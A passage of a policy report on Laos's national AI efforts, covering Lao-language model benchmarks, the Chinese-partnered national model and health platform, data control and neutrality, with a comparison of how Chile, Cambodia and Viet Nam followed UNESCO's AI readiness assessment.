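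A report that takes up 10,000 tokens in English would take up almost 70,000 in Lao with GPT-5 and about 23,000 with Gemini 3 Pro. AI companies usually charge by the token, so at the same price per token, a ministry that wanted a summary of the Lao report would pay about three times as much to use GPT-5 as to use Gemini 3 Pro.

Developers also have few ways to measure their models' mistakes in Lao. Most tests for Southeast Asian languages focus on Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and the older tests that include Lao cover only a few tasks, such as translation.

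Han and colleagues suspect that models may also confuse Lao with Thai, a closely related language with far more text online. They found this kind of confusion between two Philippine languages but did not demonstrate it in Lao. "Lawas" means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, and some models solving Ilocano maths problems about weeks began to write about health.

### Test results in Lao

Gao and colleagues wrote a test from Lao textbooks, laws and cultural sources. It has 7,000 public multiple-choice questions and translation tasks, more than 10,000 hidden questions and 500 open-ended prompts. They ran it on leading models in late 2025. The table shows the best model's percentage of correct answers in five subjects, compared with 25% for guessing.

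| Subject | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Health and environment (school) | 99.5 (GPT-5) | 99.9 |
| Natural sciences (school) | 90.0 (GPT-5) | 98.3 |
| Society and culture | 79.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 98.8 |
| Politics and law | 79.4 (GPT-5) | 99.2 |
| History and development | 68.5 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 99.0 |

The models did well on the school curriculum, much of which is similar everywhere, and worse on Laos itself. Ministral 8B, a small model that a Lao company could run cheaply, did no better than guessing on the questions about Laos.

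Han and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, using questions that professionals had translated into 12 Southeast Asian languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99.2 per cent of school maths problems in English and an average of 96.4 per cent in eight languages with less available text, including Lao. Gemma 3 27B, a model that anyone can download, fell from 96.0 to 83.6 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller one, fell from 93.2 to 36.2 per cent. The average includes languages written in the Latin alphabet, such as Malay, so weaker models may do even worse in Lao.

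These results are consistent because the best models can now reason about a maths problem in Lao almost as well as in English, but a translated maths problem doesn't test knowledge of Lao history. The gap on Lao subjects has probably narrowed since 2025, because companies have replaced all the models that scored highest on that test.

Both groups of researchers have an interest in the results. Google's models came first in most of Google's tests. Several LaoBench researchers work for China-ASEAN Information Harbor, a company in Nanning, southern China, that is involved in the Lao national model and benefits if general models look inadequate. LaoBench did not test the national model, so its results don't show whether that model knows more about Laos than its rivals.

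Adapting a model to the region does not guarantee much improvement. Han and colleagues tested SEA-LION, AI Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Its 27-billion-parameter version scored 83.8 in maths in the languages with less text, almost the same as Gemma's 83.6. A Lao model may therefore reason less well than the best foreign models. The stronger arguments for a Lao model are lower cost, better knowledge of Laos and control over the data.

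### The two projects of 2025

On 9 September 2025 the National University of Laos and a company, SX Group, agreed to develop a Lao large language model and a Lao Corpus, a standardised database of text for training the model. The Laotian Times reported that the partners will share hardware, software and databases, exchange experts and train students.

Five weeks later, on 14 October, ALO Technology Group presented the Lao National Large Language Model, which it leads in partnership with the China-Lao Information Communication Centre. ALO's president, Thanousone Phonamat, thanked the Lao and Chinese governments for entrusting the work to ALO and China-ASEAN Information Harbor, according to the Vientiane Times' *Laos launches pioneering national AI system to fuel digital economy*. The developers were then trying out a prototype and collecting text from the National Library, publishers and schools,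 while university professors helped prepare educational content for preschool through high school.

The Chinese side of the project had started earlier, in February 2025, when Laos and Guangxi, the Chinese region whose capital is Nanning, agreed to set up an AI cooperation centre. KPL's *Guangxi Joins Hands with ASEAN to Step into the AI Era* (2025) called it the first such platform between China and ASEAN. According to Xinhua's *China, Laos to jointly build AI innovation cooperation center* (2025), Guangxi wanted to cooperate on cross-border data and help ASEAN countries build an "independent and controllable AI sovereignty model", a phrase that does not specify who would control the model.

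The National University contributes to both projects, and both need a large, clean collection of Lao text. If each builds its own, Laos will duplicate the work of assembling its scarcest input. A shared corpus would also let other developers take part. Makerbox, a Lao start-up, is preparing a tool that reads Lao text aloud, its chief executive, Ken Streutker, told the Vientiane Times.

### What the government has released

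Officials and journalists have announced a national model at least three times since the October prototype. Seetao's *Nanning announces AI cooperation between Guangxi and 8 ASEAN countries* (2025), an article on a Chinese trade website, reported in December that Guangxi and Laos had opened their joint model to the Lao public for the country's 50th National Day. In April 2026 the ministry launched G-Chat v2, a messaging service for officials that includes an assistant called LaoAI. In July the minister, Santisouk, announced the launch of the "Lao AI platform".

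These are probably stages of one system, since the Vientiane Times' *Govt launches hi-tech communication platform* (2026) describes LaoAI as the national AI platform. The announcements don't identify the underlying technology. Santisouk said only that the developers had used official Lao-language data. They may have trained a model from scratch or, more cheaply, trained an existing Chinese or American model further in Lao. If they adapted an existing model, its licence and weaknesses would carry over.

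LaoAI summarises documents, drafts official letters, translates and answers questions about regulations. The ministry is also improving the platform for journalism, including analysing news and detecting fake news. Santisouk proposed a separate centre that would use AI to check for fake news and deepfakes, the Vientiane Times reported. Such a centre could expose fraud, but a model trained mainly on official texts may also classify a true report as false because it contradicts the government.

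It is unclear who controls the data, because public accounts do not identify the owner of the text that ALO collected or the location of LaoAI's servers. The training text comes largely from books and teaching materials, so a leak would do little harm. What officials type into LaoAI is far more sensitive, because it could include a draft budget or a citizen's tax dispute. Santisouk presented G-Chat as a way to protect national data and rely less on foreign platforms, but this works only if the foreign partners cannot read what officials write.

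Some of this data may eventually move to a national data centre. In June 2025 the ministry authorised a subsidiary of the Phongsavanh Group to study the feasibility of such a centre and of a government data exchange system, according to The Star's *Laos explores national data centre development to drive digital transformation* (2025).

### The health agreement with Chinese partners

On 13 February 2026, 17 days after the launch of UNESCO's country report, the ministry signed a memorandum on a National Health AI Platform. *Laos, China partner in study of AI use in healthcare* (Boulom, 2026) identifies the other signatories as three Chinese companies: China-ASEAN Information Harbor, the Zhenjiang Institute of Advanced Equipment and 520 Medical Service. The project is part of the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme.

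The memorandum provides for a feasibility study, so it does not commit Laos to buying a system. The partners will study health screening, disease analysis, telemedicine and the digitisation of medical records. They expect health to be the first field for wider cooperation on AI. Software that detects signs of disease in scans could greatly help remote clinics that have no specialist.

Lao law requires a patient's consent before anyone sends medical records abroad. Guangxi has a medical AI institute in Nanning that serves as a platform for "China-ASEAN medical intelligence sharing", according to the Vientiane Times' *Guangxi university uses AI to bridge healthcare gap with ASEAN countries*. No public source connects the institute to the Lao project, but the study should establish whether developers would bring their software to Lao hospitals or take copies of the records to China.

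### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation

Laos became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, along with China and almost 30 other countries. China had invited Laos to join, and KPL's *Laos Discusses Invitation to Join World AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) reports that Lao ministries met to discuss the invitation on 2 June, six weeks before the signing.

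WAICO aims to coordinate its members' rules, technical standards and ethical principles for AI. It also aims to train people, share technology and help developing countries catch up, according to the Vientiane Times' *Laos becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*. The Lao foreign ministry hopes membership will bring investment and technology.

WAICO's work on ethics overlaps with UNESCO's, and Laos can belong to both. But WAICO also offers access to technology, which gives the Lao government a material reason to pay attention to it. If the two bodies' advice ever conflicted, for example on surveillance, UNESCO would have less to offer the government.

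### Neutrality and the partners outside China

Two months after Laos joined WAICO, the cabinet endorsed "neutrality in technological cooperation", Российская газета reported. The phrase, which the newspaper does not define, probably means that Laos will accept technology and money from any country without taking sides in the rivalry between China and the United States. WAICO membership is compatible with this as long as it does not oblige Laos to prefer Chinese products.

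Laos does have many other partners:

- **Australia** paid for a workshop on Lao-language data in December 2025, KPL reported. It had earlier supported AI training for Lao journalists, and Standards Australia ran a course on responsible AI for more than 80 Lao leaders.
- **South Korea** is funding the training centre for civil servants' digital skills, in a project that runs from 2025 to 2029.
- **Singapore** offers advice on governance through AI Singapore, whose SEA-LION models Orlowski suggests as a basis for cooperation on Lao.
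- **Thailand's** Digital Economy Promotion Agency joined a UN training centre in teaching Lao officials about AI governance, according to Burkhanov.
- **The United Arab Emirates** is home to Menas Capital, which signed a memorandum with the ministry on 3 February 2026. KPL's *Lao Government Inks Major Tech Deals with Leading UAE Firms* (2026) says the two plan a regional digital and AI centre in Laos. The finance ministry signed another with Kaspersky's Middle East business, on cybersecurity and digital finance, according to the Vientiane Times' *Govt, UAE firms ink deal on ASEAN AI centre* (2026).

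The number of foreign partners is weak evidence of Laos's neutrality because their roles differ. Australia, South Korea, Singapore and Thailand mostly provide training and advice, which Laos could get elsewhere. Chinese partners are helping to build the national model and may build the health platform, and they would be much harder to replace. The centre planned with Menas Capital could change the balance, but so far it exists only in a memorandum.

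### Capacity or dependence

On a favourable view, the partnerships supply the AI specialists, computing power and funding that UNESCO found Laos lacked. The national model went from a prototype to a tool for civil servants in six months, which Laos could hardly have managed alone. Guangxi has trained 260 people from Viet Nam, Laos and Myanmar, according to Seetao. Cheap models made for the region could also improve public services, as ASEAN's secretary-general argued in a speech (ASEAN, 2026).

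Laos would still depend on foreign AI if it refused foreign help. Lao journalists already use the foreign tools ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. The government might have more control over a Lao model built with foreign partners than it has over any of these.

The opposing argument starts from UNESCO's warning that foreign platforms could stop local developers from building skills and products. Chinascope's *Guangxi Accelerates AI Integration as New Technologies Target ASEAN Markets* describes a division of labour with research in Beijing or Shanghai, integration in Guangxi and use in ASEAN. If Laos only takes part in the last stage, its engineers will learn to operate AI but not to make it. China-ASEAN Information Harbor adds to the risk because it is a partner in both the national model and the health study, and its staff helped write the main test of AI in Lao. Replacing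 a company becomes more expensive as it supplies more Lao systems.

The favourable view fits the training programmes well, because people keep their skills when a project ends. For the national model and the health platform, the risk of dependence is more serious, and the government has not published contract terms that would rule it out. These terms would do most to settle the question:

| Subject | Terms that build Lao capacity | Terms that deepen dependence |
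|---|---|---|
| The model | The ministry holds a full copy and may change it | The supplier runs it and sells access |
| The corpus | A Lao public body owns it and opens it to local developers | The supplier has exclusive rights |
| What officials type | It stays in Laos, and the supplier may not read or reuse it | The supplier may use it to train other products |
| Medical records | Hospitals keep them, and developers work with anonymised data | Identifiable copies leave the country |
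| Skills | Lao engineers can retrain the model by an agreed date | Foreign engineers carry out every update |
| Testing | A Lao body compares the model with others on hidden questions | The supplier tests its own product |
| Ending the contract | Laos gets its data in a standard format | Laos pays a penalty or loses the data |

Owning a copy of the model matters most, but it is not enough. Models become outdated quickly, and a ministry that could not retrain its copy would need the supplier again within a year or two. It would also need computers to run the model. Any agreement therefore has to include the terms on skills and data centres as well as the one on ownership.

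Laos has some bargaining power because any company that wants a good Lao model needs text from the National Library, Lao publishers and schools. The government could offer that text to several developers on equal terms and ask each for training, computing time or a copy of the model in return. This would be a practical form of neutrality, and Makerbox and other Lao firms could use the same text. An exclusive deal with one supplier would give away most of Laos's bargaining power.

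## What followed the same assessment in Chile, Cambodia and Viet Nam

Chile, Cambodia and Viet Nam have also gone through UNESCO's readiness assessment, and each government has since written or drafted a new AI policy. Chile's science minister publicly credited the assessment, and Cambodia's drafters cited it. The Vietnamese government's news report on its new strategy does not mention UNESCO. In all three countries, work on AI policy had started before UNESCO reported.

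### Chile

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment. It already had a National AI Policy from 2021. UNESCO's country report, *Chile* (2023), praised this policy as wide-ranging but found a pressing need to update the laws on data protection and cybersecurity. It also called on the government to build the whole UNESCO Recommendation into the policy's section on ethics, regulation and social effects.

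*RAM Methodology*, an article on the Latin American AI Index website, lists the other main recommendations. Chile should write AI strategies for its municipalities, study how AI affects culture and the environment, attract investment in infrastructure and retrain workers. It should also create a specialised body to oversee the AI policy and suggest better regulation.

Chile's government presented a revised policy in May 2024, less than a year and a half after the report. According to Indice Latam, the revision included all of UNESCO's recommendations. Aisén Etcheverry, then the science minister, called them "invaluable" for focusing the work, particularly on cultural and social effects, ethical principles and transparency.

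No minister in Cambodia or Viet Nam is known to have credited the assessment as directly as Etcheverry did. But Etcheverry's ministry helped carry out Chile's assessment, and José Guridi, the article's other main source, co-founded Foresight Consulting, the firm UNESCO hired to do it. The word "all" may also overstate the assessment's effect, since a policy can endorse a new data protection law or call for municipal strategies without bringing either about.

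Also in May 2024, the government sent Congress a bill that would classify AI systems by risk, set stricter rules for the riskier ones and allow some self-regulation. Indice Latam reports that the assessment's findings went into the bill. The assessment's link to the bill looks weaker than its link to the policy, because the article doesn't list an AI law among the main recommendations. The European Union's AI Act, which also classifies systems by risk, was another obvious model. It is unclear whether Congress has passed the bill.

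Chile would probably have revised its policy without UNESCO. In the foreword to the country report, UNESCO congratulated the government on the update it had already begun, and Guridi said the assessment coincided with that update. UNESCO could still influence what the revised policy contained, and Etcheverry claimed no more than that.

### What UNESCO found in Cambodia

Cambodia is the closest match to Laos. Its income per person is only slightly higher, and Oxford Insights gives the two countries the same score for policy capacity. In both, the ministry responsible for telecommunications was drafting an AI strategy while it worked with UNESCO on the assessment.

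The Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology (CADT), a public training and research institution, led the work from November 2024, two months before Laos began. More than 120 people from government, universities, companies and civil society reviewed a draft in February 2025 and then had two weeks to send comments.

The findings in UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025) resemble those for Laos. Only 60.7 per cent of Cambodians used the internet in 2023, specialists were scarce, and ministries had overlapping responsibilities for AI. Officials did not have to tell people when they used AI to make decisions about them. Courts had no special way to find out how an AI system worked, and no law gave people access to government information.

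Cambodia was also drafting a data protection law that would give people the right to see, correct and erase their personal data. The draft covered only private organisations, and UNESCO wanted protection against government misuse too. Laos is ahead on this point, at least on paper, because its 2017 law also applies to ministries.

UNESCO made 16 recommendations, each with a timeline, a priority and a list of possible partners. This is much more detail than the executive summary of the Lao report contains. But some priorities differ between the text and the summary table. Regulatory sandboxes are high priority in the text but medium in the table, and public awareness campaigns drop from high to low, so it is unclear how urgent UNESCO considers either measure.

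Some of the text also seems to come from other countries' assessments. The recommendation on AI literacy includes a paragraph about Saudi Arabia's progress in AI research. Officials who answered the questionnaire received Chile's answers as an example, and the advice on sandboxes draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by someone named Guridi, probably the consultant from Chile. Borrowing saves time and can spread good ideas, but it also means that a government could match much of UNESCO's advice by following common international practice, without reading its own country report.

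CADT also stood to gain from the assessment it helped to produce. UNESCO recommended that the government sustain and expand the academy's programmes, and the draft strategy makes CADT responsible for a national AI laboratory and much of the training. CADT may well be the best institution for this work.

### How much of the advice reached Cambodia's draft

Cambodia opened a public consultation on its strategy in June 2025, according to Rajah & Tann's *Announcement on the Progress of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). The consultation covered the fifth version of the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications' *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). In the draft, the ministry describes the UNESCO assessment, summarises the result and refers readers to the full report, so it used the assessment at least to describe the country's starting point.

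The whole draft is public, so anyone can compare it with UNESCO's 16 recommendations. Six have a clear match in the draft, eight have a partial match, and two, on internet access and the protection of children, have none. The table gives the most informative examples.

| UNESCO's recommendation | Cambodia's draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train more AI specialists | 1,000 technical specialists by 2027, and master's degrees in AI | Matched |
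| Improve the collection and sharing of data | A data governance policy and a national open data platform | Matched |
| Create a shared centre with computing power | A national AI laboratory that ministries, universities and companies can ask to use | Matched |
| Set up a permanent advisory body that includes companies, universities and civil society | A working group of ministries, with wider participation "as necessary" | Partly matched |
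| Set indicators for every goal and publish progress | Indicators in annual plans, and public reports at the end of 2026 and 2028 | Partly matched |
| Launch a regulatory sandbox in 2026–2027 | A feasibility study in 2027 | Partly matched |
| Reform the law on personal data, procurement, access to information and liability for AI | A governance framework and a data protection bill; nothing on procurement, access to information or liability | Partly matched |
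| Expand internet access, especially in rural areas | No measure | Absent |
| Protect children's data and pass an online child protection law | No measure | Absent |

The ministry accepted most of the advice about what to build but much less of the advice about limiting the state. Its draft supports the UNESCO Recommendation but never uses the phrase "human rights". The ministry also chose a "light-touch approach" to governing AI, although the Cambodian minister, Chea Vandeth, had signed a foreword to the country report. That foreword states that the Recommendation rests on the belief that light-touch regulation is insufficient. UNESCO's own foreword is almost word for word the same, so he may have signed a text that UNESCO supplied.

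Even the matches between Cambodia's strategy and UNESCO's report are weak evidence that the report influenced the strategy. The strategy was already in its second draft when UNESCO finished the report, and experts from the UN commission ESCAP had reviewed that draft strategy. ESCAP also helped Cambodia's science council hold a forum on AI readiness in March 2025, according to AKP's *Cambodia Prepares to Harness Potential, Mitigate Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry was already working on the AI laboratory, the data governance policy and the collection of Khmer text for a national language model.

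A planned study of AI's effects on jobs is more likely to reflect UNESCO's influence. UNESCO found almost no Cambodian data on the subject and recommended collecting some, and the ministry scheduled the study for 2026. Comparing the second draft of the strategy with the fifth would show whether the study was a late addition.

Cambodia does not appear to have adopted the strategy. It was still a draft in June 2026, a year after the consultation, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. By then, more than two-thirds of the 2025–2026 period planned for the first action plan had passed.

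The draft has no budget either. The ministry names the bodies responsible for each of the 44 measures (41 according to the introduction) and gives a timeframe for all of them except the promise of funding for new AI businesses.

UNESCO had also warned that ministries with overlapping roles might compete, and noted that political tensions sometimes delayed the assessment. In April 2025 the government assigned AI governance to the telecommunications ministry, research to the science ministry and AI education to the education ministry. Responsibilities are now clearer, but the ministries still have no shared plan. The science ministry, MISTI, has its own document, *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers innovation, ethics and inclusion.

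### Viet Nam

Viet Nam has far more AI companies, researchers and computing power than Laos. Its science ministry began the assessment in August 2024, with experts from policy institutes and government agencies. This account comes from a UNESCO summary that BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, reprinted without a date. UNESCO praised the country's "strong progress in AI governance" and called for ethics to play a larger part in it.

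Much of that progress came before the report. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam's AI Push* (2025) and the law firm's later updates give most of the dates:

- **2021:** Viet Nam issues its first national AI strategy.
- **2024:** the science ministry publishes guidelines on responsible AI, the country's first national code of AI ethics.
- **August 2024:** the UNESCO assessment begins.
- **September 2025:** the science ministry announces that a new strategy and an AI law will follow by the end of the year. By this time Viet Nam has also adopted a law on the digital technology industry, with some rules on AI.
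- **1 March 2026:** the AI law takes effect.
- **August 2026:** the government approves the new strategy.

The 2021 strategy cannot have resulted from the assessment. The ethics code almost certainly did not either, since UNESCO could hardly have finished its report in the year the assessment began. The digital technology law, which required stricter treatment of high-risk systems and disclosure when people deal with AI, may also have come before the report.

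The AI law and the new strategy are more plausible results of the assessment. The science ministry led the assessment and announced both, so its officials could have used the findings before UNESCO published anything. By September 2025 they had chosen six principles for the law, including transparency, accountability and risk-based regulation. These fit the UNESCO Recommendation, but also the European approach and Viet Nam's own earlier rules. Tilleke & Gibbins does not connect the law with the assessment.

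*Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (Kim Loan, 2026), on the government's news site, lists the new strategy's nine pillars, the last of which is safe and trustworthy AI. By 2030 the government wants AI to support every online public service and help process every administrative file. It also wants at least five shared AI platforms, ten competitive Vietnamese brands and eight Vietnamese-language models.

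These targets all measure how much AI the country uses or produces, not whether the systems treat people fairly or whether anyone can contest a decision. Both matter a great deal if software helps to process every application. UNESCO's call for more attention to ethics may have influenced the strategy, but the reported targets don't reflect it. The AI law may give people more protection, because its rules bind those who develop, provide and use AI.

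Viet Nam has been more specific about funding than Cambodia. In 2025 the government planned to reserve at least 40 per cent of its National Technology Innovation Fund for AI projects. The 2026 strategy adds state contracts, public–private partnerships and international investment funds, but Kim Loan gives no total.

### The three countries side by side

| | Chile | Cambodia | Viet Nam |
|---|---|---|---|
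| AI policy before the assessment | National policy of 2021 | Only measures within wider digital policies | National strategy of 2021 |
| UNESCO's report | 2023 | 2025 | Date not known; assessment began in August 2024 |
| Later policy | Revised policy, May 2024 | Draft strategy, June 2025 | New strategy, August 2026 |
| Time from report to adopted policy | Less than a year and a half | Not adopted as of June 2026 | Not known; two years from the start of the assessment |
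| Recommendations adopted | All, according to Indice Latam | None formally; the draft matches 6 of 16 and partly matches 8 | Not known |
| Binding AI law | Bill sent to Congress in May 2024; passage not confirmed | None | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Money committed | No amount known | No budget in the draft | At least 40% of one fund planned for AI; no total known |
| Direct evidence of a link | Statement by the science minister | Citation in the draft | None known |

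Viet Nam has the strongest law and the clearest funding of the three countries, but the least public evidence that UNESCO influenced either. Cambodia's drafters cited the assessment, yet the country has neither an adopted strategy nor an AI law. With only three countries, this pattern could be chance, but it may also be that a government's money, staff and political priorities affect what it achieves more than an assessment does.

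### Why the order of events proves little

A policy that follows a UNESCO report is not necessarily a result of it, because governments that already plan to write a strategy are the most likely to want an assessment. UNESCO also looks for such governments, and it chose Cambodia to support the country's work on a national AI strategy. The plan for a strategy therefore helped bring about the assessment, and the strategy would probably have followed even if the assessment had no effect.

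Suppose eight of ten assessed countries adopted a strategy within two years, compared with three of ten others. If all eight had appointed drafters before the assessment began, the difference might show only that UNESCO had picked countries that were about to act, not that the assessment had succeeded.

According to a Stanford University report cited in the Cambodian draft, 75 countries had a national AI strategy or something similar as of 2023. Chile was the first country to complete the UNESCO assessment, and its report dates from that same year, so nearly all of those governments must have written their strategies without the assessment.

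The assessment could still change what a strategy contains. Researchers could test this by comparing successive drafts from one country, and by comparing assessed countries with similar countries that drafted strategies without an assessment. If new legal rights appeared mainly in the assessed countries' strategies, that would be good evidence that UNESCO's assessment was partly responsible.

The evidence for UNESCO's influence is modest so far. Judging by Etcheverry's statement, the assessment probably affected the ethical and social parts of Chile's policy. In Cambodia, the assessment supplied part of the diagnosis and perhaps a few measures. No comparable evidence is available for Viet Nam.

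### What the comparison suggests for Laos

If Laos follows Cambodia's pattern, the final strategy will cite the assessment and include much of its advice on skills, data and language. The advice most likely to be left out is about legal limits on the government. The Lao draft seems to go further than Cambodia's on this point, since it includes AI-specific legal frameworks. But Cambodia's ministry also worked closely with UNESCO and still left out procurement, access to information and liability.

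Laos started the assessment later than Cambodia but is further along in the formal process, because its cabinet has given approval in principle. Cambodia's delay also suggests that a revised Lao draft could still wait a long time for final approval, particularly after a change of prime minister.

Viet Nam may have more influence on Lao law than UNESCO does. It is a neighbouring one-party state, and Lao legislators have already adopted a constitutional article that closely resembles a Vietnamese one. If they also adopted Viet Nam's duty to disclose the use of AI and applied it to public offices, an applicant refused welfare by software would at least learn that software was involved. Viet Nam's example also weakens the argument that a one-party state cannot pass binding rules on AI, though it leaves open how far such rules restrain the state itself.

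Chile is a less useful guide for Laos because it is much richer, has competitive elections, and already had an AI policy to revise, while Laos is writing its first. The Lao minister called the assessment a "strategic compass", which resembles Etcheverry's praise, but Etcheverry was speaking about a policy the government had already presented to the public.

These three cases cannot be used to predict what Laos will do, because dozens of countries have used the assessment and these three may not be typical. The evidence from them is also mostly about documents and laws, and almost none of it shows whether patients, taxpayers or welfare applicants are better off.

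Cambodia published its draft for consultation, so outsiders could see that rural internet access and child protection were missing while there was still time to add them. The Lao ministry is revising its own draft now and could, with little effort, publish it for consultation before it goes back to the cabinet.
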